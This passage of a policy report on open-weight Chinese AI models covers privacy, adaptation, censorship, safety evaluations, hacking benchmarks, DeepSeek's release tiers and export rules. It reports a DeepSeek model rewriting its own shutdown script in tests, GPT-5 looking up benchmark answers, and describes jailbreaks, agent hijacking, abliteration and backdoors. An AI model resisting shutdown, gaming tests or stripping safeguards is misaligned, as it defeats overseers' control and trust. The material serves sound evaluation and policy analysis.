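Better data helped more than twice as much as the new design, and Yandex had to collect and prepare that data itself. The comparison understates the value of published designs, because the starting recipe already used one from Alibaba. It still suggests that the data the labs withhold is one of the most valuable parts of their work.

### Privacy and the cost of hardware

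A hospital or law firm that runs an open model on its own computers keeps its records in the building and can decide when to update the model and what to log. With a closed model, it has this kind of control only if the developer agrees.

Many users of open models get no such protection. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that people who use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own apps and APIs give those companies control of their data, which may be sent to China. Using a host they trust reduces this risk, but they must then rely on it to protect their data.

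The most capable models are also impractical for most people to run. Kimi K3's four-bit weights take up 1.5 terabytes, which would require the memory of 19 Nvidia H100 chips, and processing text would require more. The equipment would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). A large company or a group of universities could afford this, but most users will have to use K3 through a hosting service.

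Someone who wants complete privacy at home can have it with a small model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, but must accept weaker results.

### Adapting models to other languages and special uses

Developers can adapt a model without repeating its original training. One cheap method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a matrix of weights W unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training only A and B takes much less memory, so a small team can adapt a modest model to medical records or a company's own code.

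Jin and colleagues found that the best models adapted by outside developers repeatedly matched or beat the official release in every size class, with the largest advantage among small models. The comparison favors the adapted models, since the best of many attempts on a public test will score well partly by luck, and some developers may have trained for that test. But the results suggest that people outside the labs can make useful improvements.

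Adapting a model to a new language is harder, because a model learns most of its facts during pre-training. Yandex's previous model, which it built by training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on more Russian text, scored 65.9% on HardMultiQA, Yandex's test of difficult factual questions in Russian. The smaller and newer Qwen3.5-35B, without Yandex's training, scored 47.2%. The two models differ in size, so the extra Russian text explains only part of the gap.

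This kind of adaptation takes a lot of computation. If Yandex used three trillion tokens, the extra training took about 4 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than pre-training its new, smaller model from scratch. Russian also has far more written text than most languages. An open model is a helpful starting point for a language with little text and little funding, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has collected.

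### Does open release spread power more widely?

When several companies can run and modify the same model, no single developer decides who may use it or at what price. Users can also leave a lab quickly. Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, though this counts only the ten most-used open models each month.

But the market for open models has become concentrated too. The share of newly published derived models built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Developers who build on Qwen can keep the version they have, but they depend on Alibaba for a better one. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, and few organisations have the chips and data to train a replacement.

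The service used to run a model can also create dependence. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei offers DeepSeek's models through its cloud in South Africa and elsewhere in the region. A government that buys this service gets a free model but relies on Huawei for the computers that run it. Open release therefore weakens the developer's control over existing models much more than it weakens the position of large technology companies as a group.

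### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could suddenly cut off access to a closed model. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the government applied export controls to both.

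The order barred access by foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

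| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government imposes controls and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back earlier, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Foreign partners waited longer. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

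Zhipu, a Chinese lab that had just released GLM-5.2, responded that advanced AI should not be subject to withdrawal "by a handful of rules at any moment". Some European lawmakers called the American power to impose such cut-offs a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the episode as a further step towards making them normal, and proposed measures to make Europe more independent.

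The withdrawal did limited harm. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. The order covered only the two new models, and Anthropic's older ones were probably better substitutes than any open model. DeepSeek's V4 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Moonshot did not announce K3 until two weeks after Fable 5 returned.

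The precedent matters more than those 19 days. An organisation with its own copy of an open model and its own chips would keep working through a much wider or longer cut-off. One that rents an open model from an American cloud company would have less protection, because the government could restrict that company too. Owning a copy also doesn't guarantee access to the next version. Because nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, a lab can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

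### Political censorship in the weights

Chinese developers have to follow the government's content rules when they offer models to the public in China. Meinhardt and colleagues note that these rules can affect every stage of development, from the choice of training text to post-training. A developer's app may also filter the model's answers. Someone who downloads the weights avoids that filter but still gets whatever training put into the model.

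In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* (2025), the testing company Promptfoo put 1,360 politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek-R1, which refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo wrote the questions to provoke refusals, so the rate in ordinary use would be far lower.

A model can also answer the question misleadingly. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. CAISI is part of a rival government and chose which narratives to test, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

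Further training can remove most refusals. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity had experts identify about 300 censored topics, gathered some 40,000 prompts about them and trained R1 to answer them factually. It tested the result, R1 1776, on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and reported that the censorship was gone and that the model reasoned about as well as before. Meinhardt and colleagues also conclude, from several investigations, that users can remove the restrictions fairly easily.

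However, compressing the model may partly undo this change. Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built software that searches for subjects a model avoids. They found that the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 answered freely in its original form, but gave some censored responses again when its weights were stored with fewer bits. This particularly affects people who run models at home, because they often compress them to fit in memory.

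Slanted answers are probably harder to remove than refusals. A refusal is obvious, and software can count it. An answer that leaves out an event may look complete to a reader who has never heard of the event, and a developer can't correct an omission that nobody has noticed. These studies tested models from 2025, so the rates for V4 or K3 could be quite different. A company that uses a Chinese model only to write code may never encounter the problem, while a school that uses one to teach modern history would need to check its answers carefully.

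## How safe are the released models, and what do their developers do about risk?

The open-weight models of 2026 will help with hacking tasks that leading closed services block, and anyone who downloads one can remove the refusals it does have. They are still weaker at these tasks than the best closed models with their safeguards off, although Zhipu's GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August. Chinese labs have published little about their models' dangerous abilities, and DeepSeek did not release a policy for handling such abilities until 3 December.

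### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The developer of a closed service trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate programs that screen prompts and answers, watches for suspicious accounts, and can ban users or withdraw the model. Only the refusal training comes with a downloaded copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses the other protections once it releases a model for download, because people can run and share copies without anyone monitoring them.

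Refusal training is also easy to undo. A little further training can remove it, and did remove most of R1's political refusals. Someone who has the weights can instead use abliteration, which means finding the internal activity associated with refusing and suppressing it. Either method takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to produce the model.

Other protections are still useful after someone downloads a model. One is resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and an agent that reads them obeys the attacker instead of its user. An honest user has no reason to remove this resistance.

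### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to open models in 2024 and found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison.

The argument that a new open model adds little risk is that attackers already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools and last month's open models. Defenders get the new model too. Zhipu claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American models from helping.

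The reply is that open models should be compared with the best model an attacker can use. A closed model may be more capable, but it is of limited use to an attacker if it refuses their requests and its developer can close their account. A better open model can therefore add to the danger even if it is six months behind the best closed models. The lag lets defenders use the strongest closed models to fix flaws before attackers have comparable open ones, but it has been shrinking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the closed frontier in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open models of early and mid-2025.

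CNAS (2026) argued in June for judging Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of how far they trail the frontier. This is sensible for the most serious harms, because a model six months behind the frontier can still be dangerous if frontier models were already dangerous six months ago.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

CAISI, the US testing centre that measured political slant in DeepSeek's models, is part of the Commerce Department. It downloads Chinese models where it can and runs them on its own servers.

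| Published | Model | Ability | Harmful requests | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every test | R1-0528 answered 94% under a jailbreak; US models 8% | 12 times as likely as US frontier models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks | Not covered | Not covered |
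| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older | Not covered | Not covered |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about 6 months older | Refused most openly malicious requests, but no exploit tasks | No published attack worked |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Hacking only: above GLM-5.2, well below the US leaders | Attempted the attacks it was set | Not covered |

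A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. The 94% in CAISI's first evaluation came from using a common jailbreak on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had already found R1 easy to manipulate, and SecurityWeek reported that their automated jailbreaks succeeded on all 50 harmful prompts they tried.

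CAISI found only a modest advance when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking. The model solved 40% of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the same share as V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5% (CAISI).

To compare V4-Pro with other models, CAISI fitted a single ability score θ to each model's results and a difficulty δ to each task, so that

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the published scale, each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4-Pro's odds of success on any given task. If V4-Pro had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

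GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek's earlier models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried the most effective of 31 published hijacking attacks for each situation, and none worked. An automated search for new attacks did succeed, taking longer than with other open models but less time than with closed American ones. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, and jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

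But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI gave it a software flaw and asked it to build a working attack. Security staff also build such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, so a model that always refused would be less useful to them, but an attacker can get the same help by not mentioning the motive.

### How fair are these comparisons?

CAISI tests open models without external safeguards but tests closed American models as the public gets them, with screening programs running. This fairly represents what someone gets by downloading the weights. It doesn't show how safe Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own service is, or whether Chinese labs are worse than American labs at training models to refuse harmful requests. A comparison with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss would better answer the question about training.

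For the capability tests, CAISI did the reverse and switched off the American models' outer safeguards where it could. That is the right way to measure ability, but the public can't use the closed models without those safeguards. Readers who combine the two sets of results could therefore overestimate what an attacker can get from a closed service.

Several tests are also small. With 30 malicious requests, each answer changes the result by more than three percentage points. The biology test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct.

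Closed models may have gained a little from cheating. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up an answer to a Cybench puzzle online. Even if each lookup had added a whole puzzle to GPT-5's score, the three would account for only 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over Kimi K2 Thinking.

CAISI belongs to a rival government, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick used its 2025 results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models. It found that V4-Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. The hijacking result makes it hard to accept the claim in an August commentary, CNAS (2026), that Chinese safeguards are "consistently weak".

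Ordinary tests could also miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways that standard evaluations don't detect. The risk of a hidden backdoor applies to any lab's model, but a company has more reason to worry when the model it installs comes from a rival state.

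### Hacking ability in the 2026 models

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. CAISI found it well behind at the harder task of turning flaws into attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as having strong technical skills and doing best on short, bounded tasks.

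In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network with about 20 machines and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

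A low success rate may not protect a badly defended network. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance, ten attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Attempts with these models are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, nine failed attempts might well alert someone.

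Zhipu released GLM-5.3 a month after K3. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives models 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and scores how far they get towards taking control.

| Model | Weights | Government testers | Zhipu's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21–24% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | | 54.4% |
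| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | | 76.5% |

Zhipu's figures for GLM-5.2 and K3 nearly match the government ones, which makes its 54.4% for GLM-5.3 more credible. If that figure is right, an open model had almost caught up with Mythos Preview on this test within five months. UK AISI counts the jump in abilities with Mythos Preview among the largest it has seen, and had warned that its estimate of open models' lag could not be used to predict whether they would repeat that jump.

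OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models this good at hacking would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm may exceed the threat, because K3 achieved full control in none of the 41 ExploitBench cases, while the best closed models averaged 20. But K3 was by then weaker than GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3's total score of 54.4% doesn't show how often it achieved full control, because the score also gives credit for partial progress.

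There is less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Axios reported in August that the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. An open-source agent program can run on a closed model, so this case alone doesn't show that open weights made the attack possible.

### Biology and loss of control

Biological risk has had less public testing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology and offensive hacking tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

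These results show that GLM-5.2's refusals are weak in biology, but not that it would help someone make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Measuring that would require having people do laboratory work with and without the model. The joint test of K3 covered only hacking, so its results can't be applied to biology.

Chinese testers have examined whether models resist human control. According to ChinaTechNews, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, found in late November 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. The test situation was artificial, and this kind of behaviour can change a lot with the wording of the instructions.

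CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT put one in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk. That leaves two in higher-risk categories. CAICT has kept most of its results anonymous, so companies can't use them to choose between these models.

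### What the labs publish about risk

DeepSeek's fullest safety evaluation is in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, which came out eight months after the weights. The researchers tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and their own questions. They rated the model's safety on its own as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and found it much better with the filter DeepSeek runs on its service. They also acknowledged that people could train an open model to drop its protections.

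DeepSeek did not do the same for its next flagship, V4. The eight-page model card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers the design, the licence, intended uses and privacy in the training data, but has no section on dangerous abilities or safety tests.

Zhipu published no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu reports scores on three hacking tests and writes that the ability "developed faster than we expected". That was partly Zhipu's own doing, since it had specifically trained the model to find security flaws, according to Axios. The card has no results on refusals or misuse. Publishing only capability scores helps attackers see what a model is good for and leaves users without evidence of how well its safeguards work.

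Moonshot published K3's weights and technical report four days after the joint test appeared. The report describes the engineering in detail, but outsiders know little about how Moonshot tested the model. Nvidia's model card for K3 lists the collection and labelling of test data as undisclosed.

The labs made safety commitments before they disclosed much. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that concern about AI risk was growing in China as the country's models improved. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, voluntarily committed through China's AI Industry Alliance to test their models for dangers and be open about the models' limits. Zhipu had already signed the international commitments made in Seoul that May, which call for companies to set limits on acceptable risk and hold back models that exceed them.

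Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI offer a more detailed scheme, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets red lines for outcomes that nobody should accept and yellow lines for situations that could lead to them. Below the yellow lines, a developer may deploy a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the yellow and red lines, the developer needs stronger protections and controlled deployment, and beyond a red line it should stop. The scheme fits open weights badly because a developer cannot control or monitor a model once people have downloaded it.

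### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's December policy is meant to address that problem. It uses red-line categories from version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones.

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
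|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, protective measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The same approval, and only if the analysis shows a safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek will test every model meant for open release without its service's filters. This is an important improvement because downloaders will get the model without those filters. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to iFeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It will also state in future model cards which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish.

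The tiers are a version of marginal risk and share its main weakness, which is that the baseline rises for every lab once one of them publishes a stronger model. If each new open model were 10% more capable than the last, none would add much on its own, but ten in a row would multiply capability by 2.6. DeepSeek could put a model in L1 only because Moonshot had already published a more dangerous one.

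A model's rating also depends on which test is used. By Zhipu's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.6%, which would make GLM-5.3 L3. On ExploitBench it was 22 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make it L2. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, so the rating also depends heavily on who does the judging.

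The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It invites outside experts when it considers them necessary (Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek says the teams evaluating safety will be independent of those managing releases, but all the committee's regular voting members appear to work for the company. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of L3 models. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

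### Who has delayed or withheld a model

Zhipu is the clearest case of a Chinese lab delaying open weights because of safety risks. It launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. According to *GLM-5.3*, it published them on 25 August, three days early. Eleven days is enough to find and fix some problems, but it gives defenders little time to repair software. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after the weights were released. It has since delayed the weights of GLM-5.4 for safety work too.

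The other cases are weaker. Moonshot released K3's weights on schedule, and there is no sign that the government test led it to change anything. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, but apparently for commercial reasons. DeepSeek has published the weights of all its main models so far and has yet to apply its new policy to a difficult case.

American labs restrict their most dangerous models for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the versions most capable of hacking. Liu also reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, a much more expensive delay than Zhipu's.

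### Does a shortage of chips reduce safety work?

A chip shortage could reduce safety work, because safety tests, experiments on safeguards and programs that screen every request all need chips that a lab could otherwise use to train models or serve paying customers. But no lab has published how much of its compute goes to safety, and there is no direct evidence that the export controls have reduced it.

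The low cost of testing suggests that a shortage of chips is not the main obstacle to it. By UK AISI's estimates, ten attempts at the simulated network attack would cost about $12 with V4-Pro and $460 with GLM-5.2. Pre-training V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million at the rental prices DeepSeek uses. A serious testing programme would include many more tests and experts to design them. But DeepSeek ran millions of sandboxes to train V4.1-Flash. It could have used a few thousand to look for dangerous behaviour, and publishing the results would not require any extra chips.

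Zhipu's record also suggests that a chip shortage doesn't necessarily prevent safety work. The company is on the Entity List and had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but its GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open models CAISI tested. A shortage would more plausibly hurt the screening of a popular service, because each request takes more compute to screen, but screening doesn't protect downloaded models. Pressure to release before rivals, a lack of safety staff and different priorities could all explain why developers disclose so little at least as well as scarce compute does.

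## What rules do governments now place on these models?

Besides controlling chips, governments restrict the companies that build open-weight models, the public bodies that want to use them, and the transfer of weights abroad. The United States mostly restricts companies and public bodies. It limits exports to Zhipu and has told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but Americans can still download and run both labs' models. China makes companies register before they send listed AI technology abroad. The European Union requires every developer to disclose some information, and it requires safety tests for the largest models.

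### The American control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its chip licences, also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

The rule exempted published weights. American export law generally doesn't control information that anyone can get and pass on freely, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied this principle to weights. It judged that the benefits of letting developers publish them "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would need to steal a model when a better one was free. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have exempted more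 closed models.

The leading Chinese models would probably have been far below the limit even without the exemption. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would have reached 10²⁶ operations only after

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

of pre-training, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The government can still restrict individual models, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic could switch those models off, but a developer can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

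### Zhipu on the Entity List

BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. Suppliers now need a licence to send the company anything that US export rules cover, including chips, ordinary software and unpublished technical data.

The listing restricts what Zhipu can buy, as Brand and Lambert note. It doesn't stop an American company from downloading GLM-5.3, because the company is receiving the weights from Zhipu, not supplying anything to it. Zhipu has released several stronger models since it was listed. The listing may still have slowed it down, but the general controls already kept the best AI chips from every Chinese lab, so the extra effect is hard to see.

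### The federal order on DeepSeek

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order telling civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had. The order uses a 2018 law on risky suppliers, under which a council of agencies reviews a supplier and recommends action. DHS can then issue an order for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence can issue orders for their own (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

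The US Department of Homeland Security's order that federal civilian agencies remove DeepSeek doesn't apply to their national security systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that a December 2025 law had already targeted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

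An agency can ask for an exception if, for example, removing DeepSeek would interfere with essential work. It must apply within 60 days of the order's issue, and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, decides. The order is dated 24 July, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, didn't publish it until 20 October. Counted from July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny notes that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days.

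Most of the risks that DHS lists come from DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, its sign-up process collects personal information, and prompts could reveal government business. These risks don't apply to a copy of the weights running on an agency's own computers. DHS also warns that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which would still be a risk for an agency running its own copy. Weights are only numbers, but the code that comes with them could be malicious, and training could have hidden a backdoor in the model's behaviour.

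The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase that could mean several things.

| Product | Does the order cover it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or API | Yes |
| An American company's software with a DeepSeek model inside | Yes |
| A model made by further training DeepSeek's weights, such as Perplexity's R1 1776 | Probably |
| A model trained partly on DeepSeek's outputs | Unclear |
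| A model that uses a design DeepSeek published, such as Arcee's Trinity | Probably not |

Brand and Lambert ask whether the order covers Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models. If it did, agencies would lose one of the main American alternatives to DeepSeek.

Tracking third-party uses of DeepSeek's models will also be a major challenge, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026). A supplier can run a downloaded model under its own brand, so an agency may have to rely on the supplier to say which model it uses.

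Huxiu expects DeepSeek to lose almost no revenue directly, because it had few if any federal customers. The larger effect could be on American software companies that sell to both the government and private customers. Maintaining one product with DeepSeek and another without it costs money, so some will probably drop DeepSeek altogether. They could replace it with another Chinese model, such as Kimi or Qwen, which Huxiu reports the order names as concerns but does not ban.

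### State and foreign bans

Several American states acted much earlier. By February 2025, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek, and lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas had proposed bills that also covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order applies to state employees' devices, contractors using state equipment and anyone on a state wireless network, including visitors.

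South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in the same month. These early bans mainly addressed the app and its handling of data. They are a reasonable way to keep official information off Chinese servers, but they have little to do with the dangers of publishing weights.

### Support for American open models

The US government has encouraged American developers to publish weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models could become global standards and proposed giving start-ups and universities better access to computing power. A month later the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to a project, led by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, to develop fully open models.

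Most of the investment has been private. Reflection, for example, released Beam 1.0, which has 23 billion active parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In October 2026, Brand and Lambert called it the strongest American model with such a licence and praised how few tokens it needs to finish a task. They also wrote that Nvidia's latest mid-sized Nemotron, with 120 billion parameters, can run on a powerful laptop. Both models give companies an alternative to Chinese weights, although Moonshot's best open model is still stronger. Lambert thinks the DHS order strengthens the case for American open models, but he is not neutral, because he campaigns for them.

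Federal buying rules could work against this support. In August 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir objected that a proposed contract clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In October the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, issued a version for immediate use that incorporated some of the comments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Supplier rules often require a company to vouch for what it sells, which is harder when somebody else trained the model.

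### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Commentators disagreed about how this would affect open models. Huxiu wrote that a limit of two trillion parameters would directly hit Moonshot's plan to distribute the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 through Amazon's cloud, AWS. Brand and Lambert thought the reaction was overblown because open-source technology would be approved automatically.

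China has drafted a revision of its catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, reports that the draft would restrict exports of models above two trillion parameters, exclude models that are already open, and give future open releases automatic licences. The Ministry of Commerce's answers to journalists, in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), explain how the draft would treat other kinds of business.

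| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| Passes on technology that is already public | Not covered |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Gives a foreign cloud company unpublished weights of a restricted model | Licence needed |

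Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3 since July, so it probably counts as public. If so, AWS could host it without an export licence, and Huxiu's conclusion would be wrong for this model.

The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) excludes technology that has become public through open source, academic papers or similar means, but Moonshot's licence leaves some doubt about whether K3 qualifies. The licence makes large hosts sign an agreement with Moonshot, so K3 isn't open source in the usual sense. The announcement also requires companies to register when they license Chinese technology for use abroad, as such an agreement does. The exclusion seems to depend on whether the technology is public, which favours Moonshot, but officials could read it more narrowly. The draft poses a clearer problem for any future model that Moonshot wants to give AWS before publishing the weights.

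China's draft export rules would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the legal term for the data most important to national security and the economy. They would also ban exports of high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A model of any size trained on "important data", the next category down, would need an export licence.

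The draft treats hacking in a similar way. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find such flaws, so a successor might be restricted even if it had fewer than two trillion parameters. Publishing it would presumably still qualify for an automatic licence, so the control would be weakest for open releases, which spread the ability most widely.

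### Registration and the November deadline

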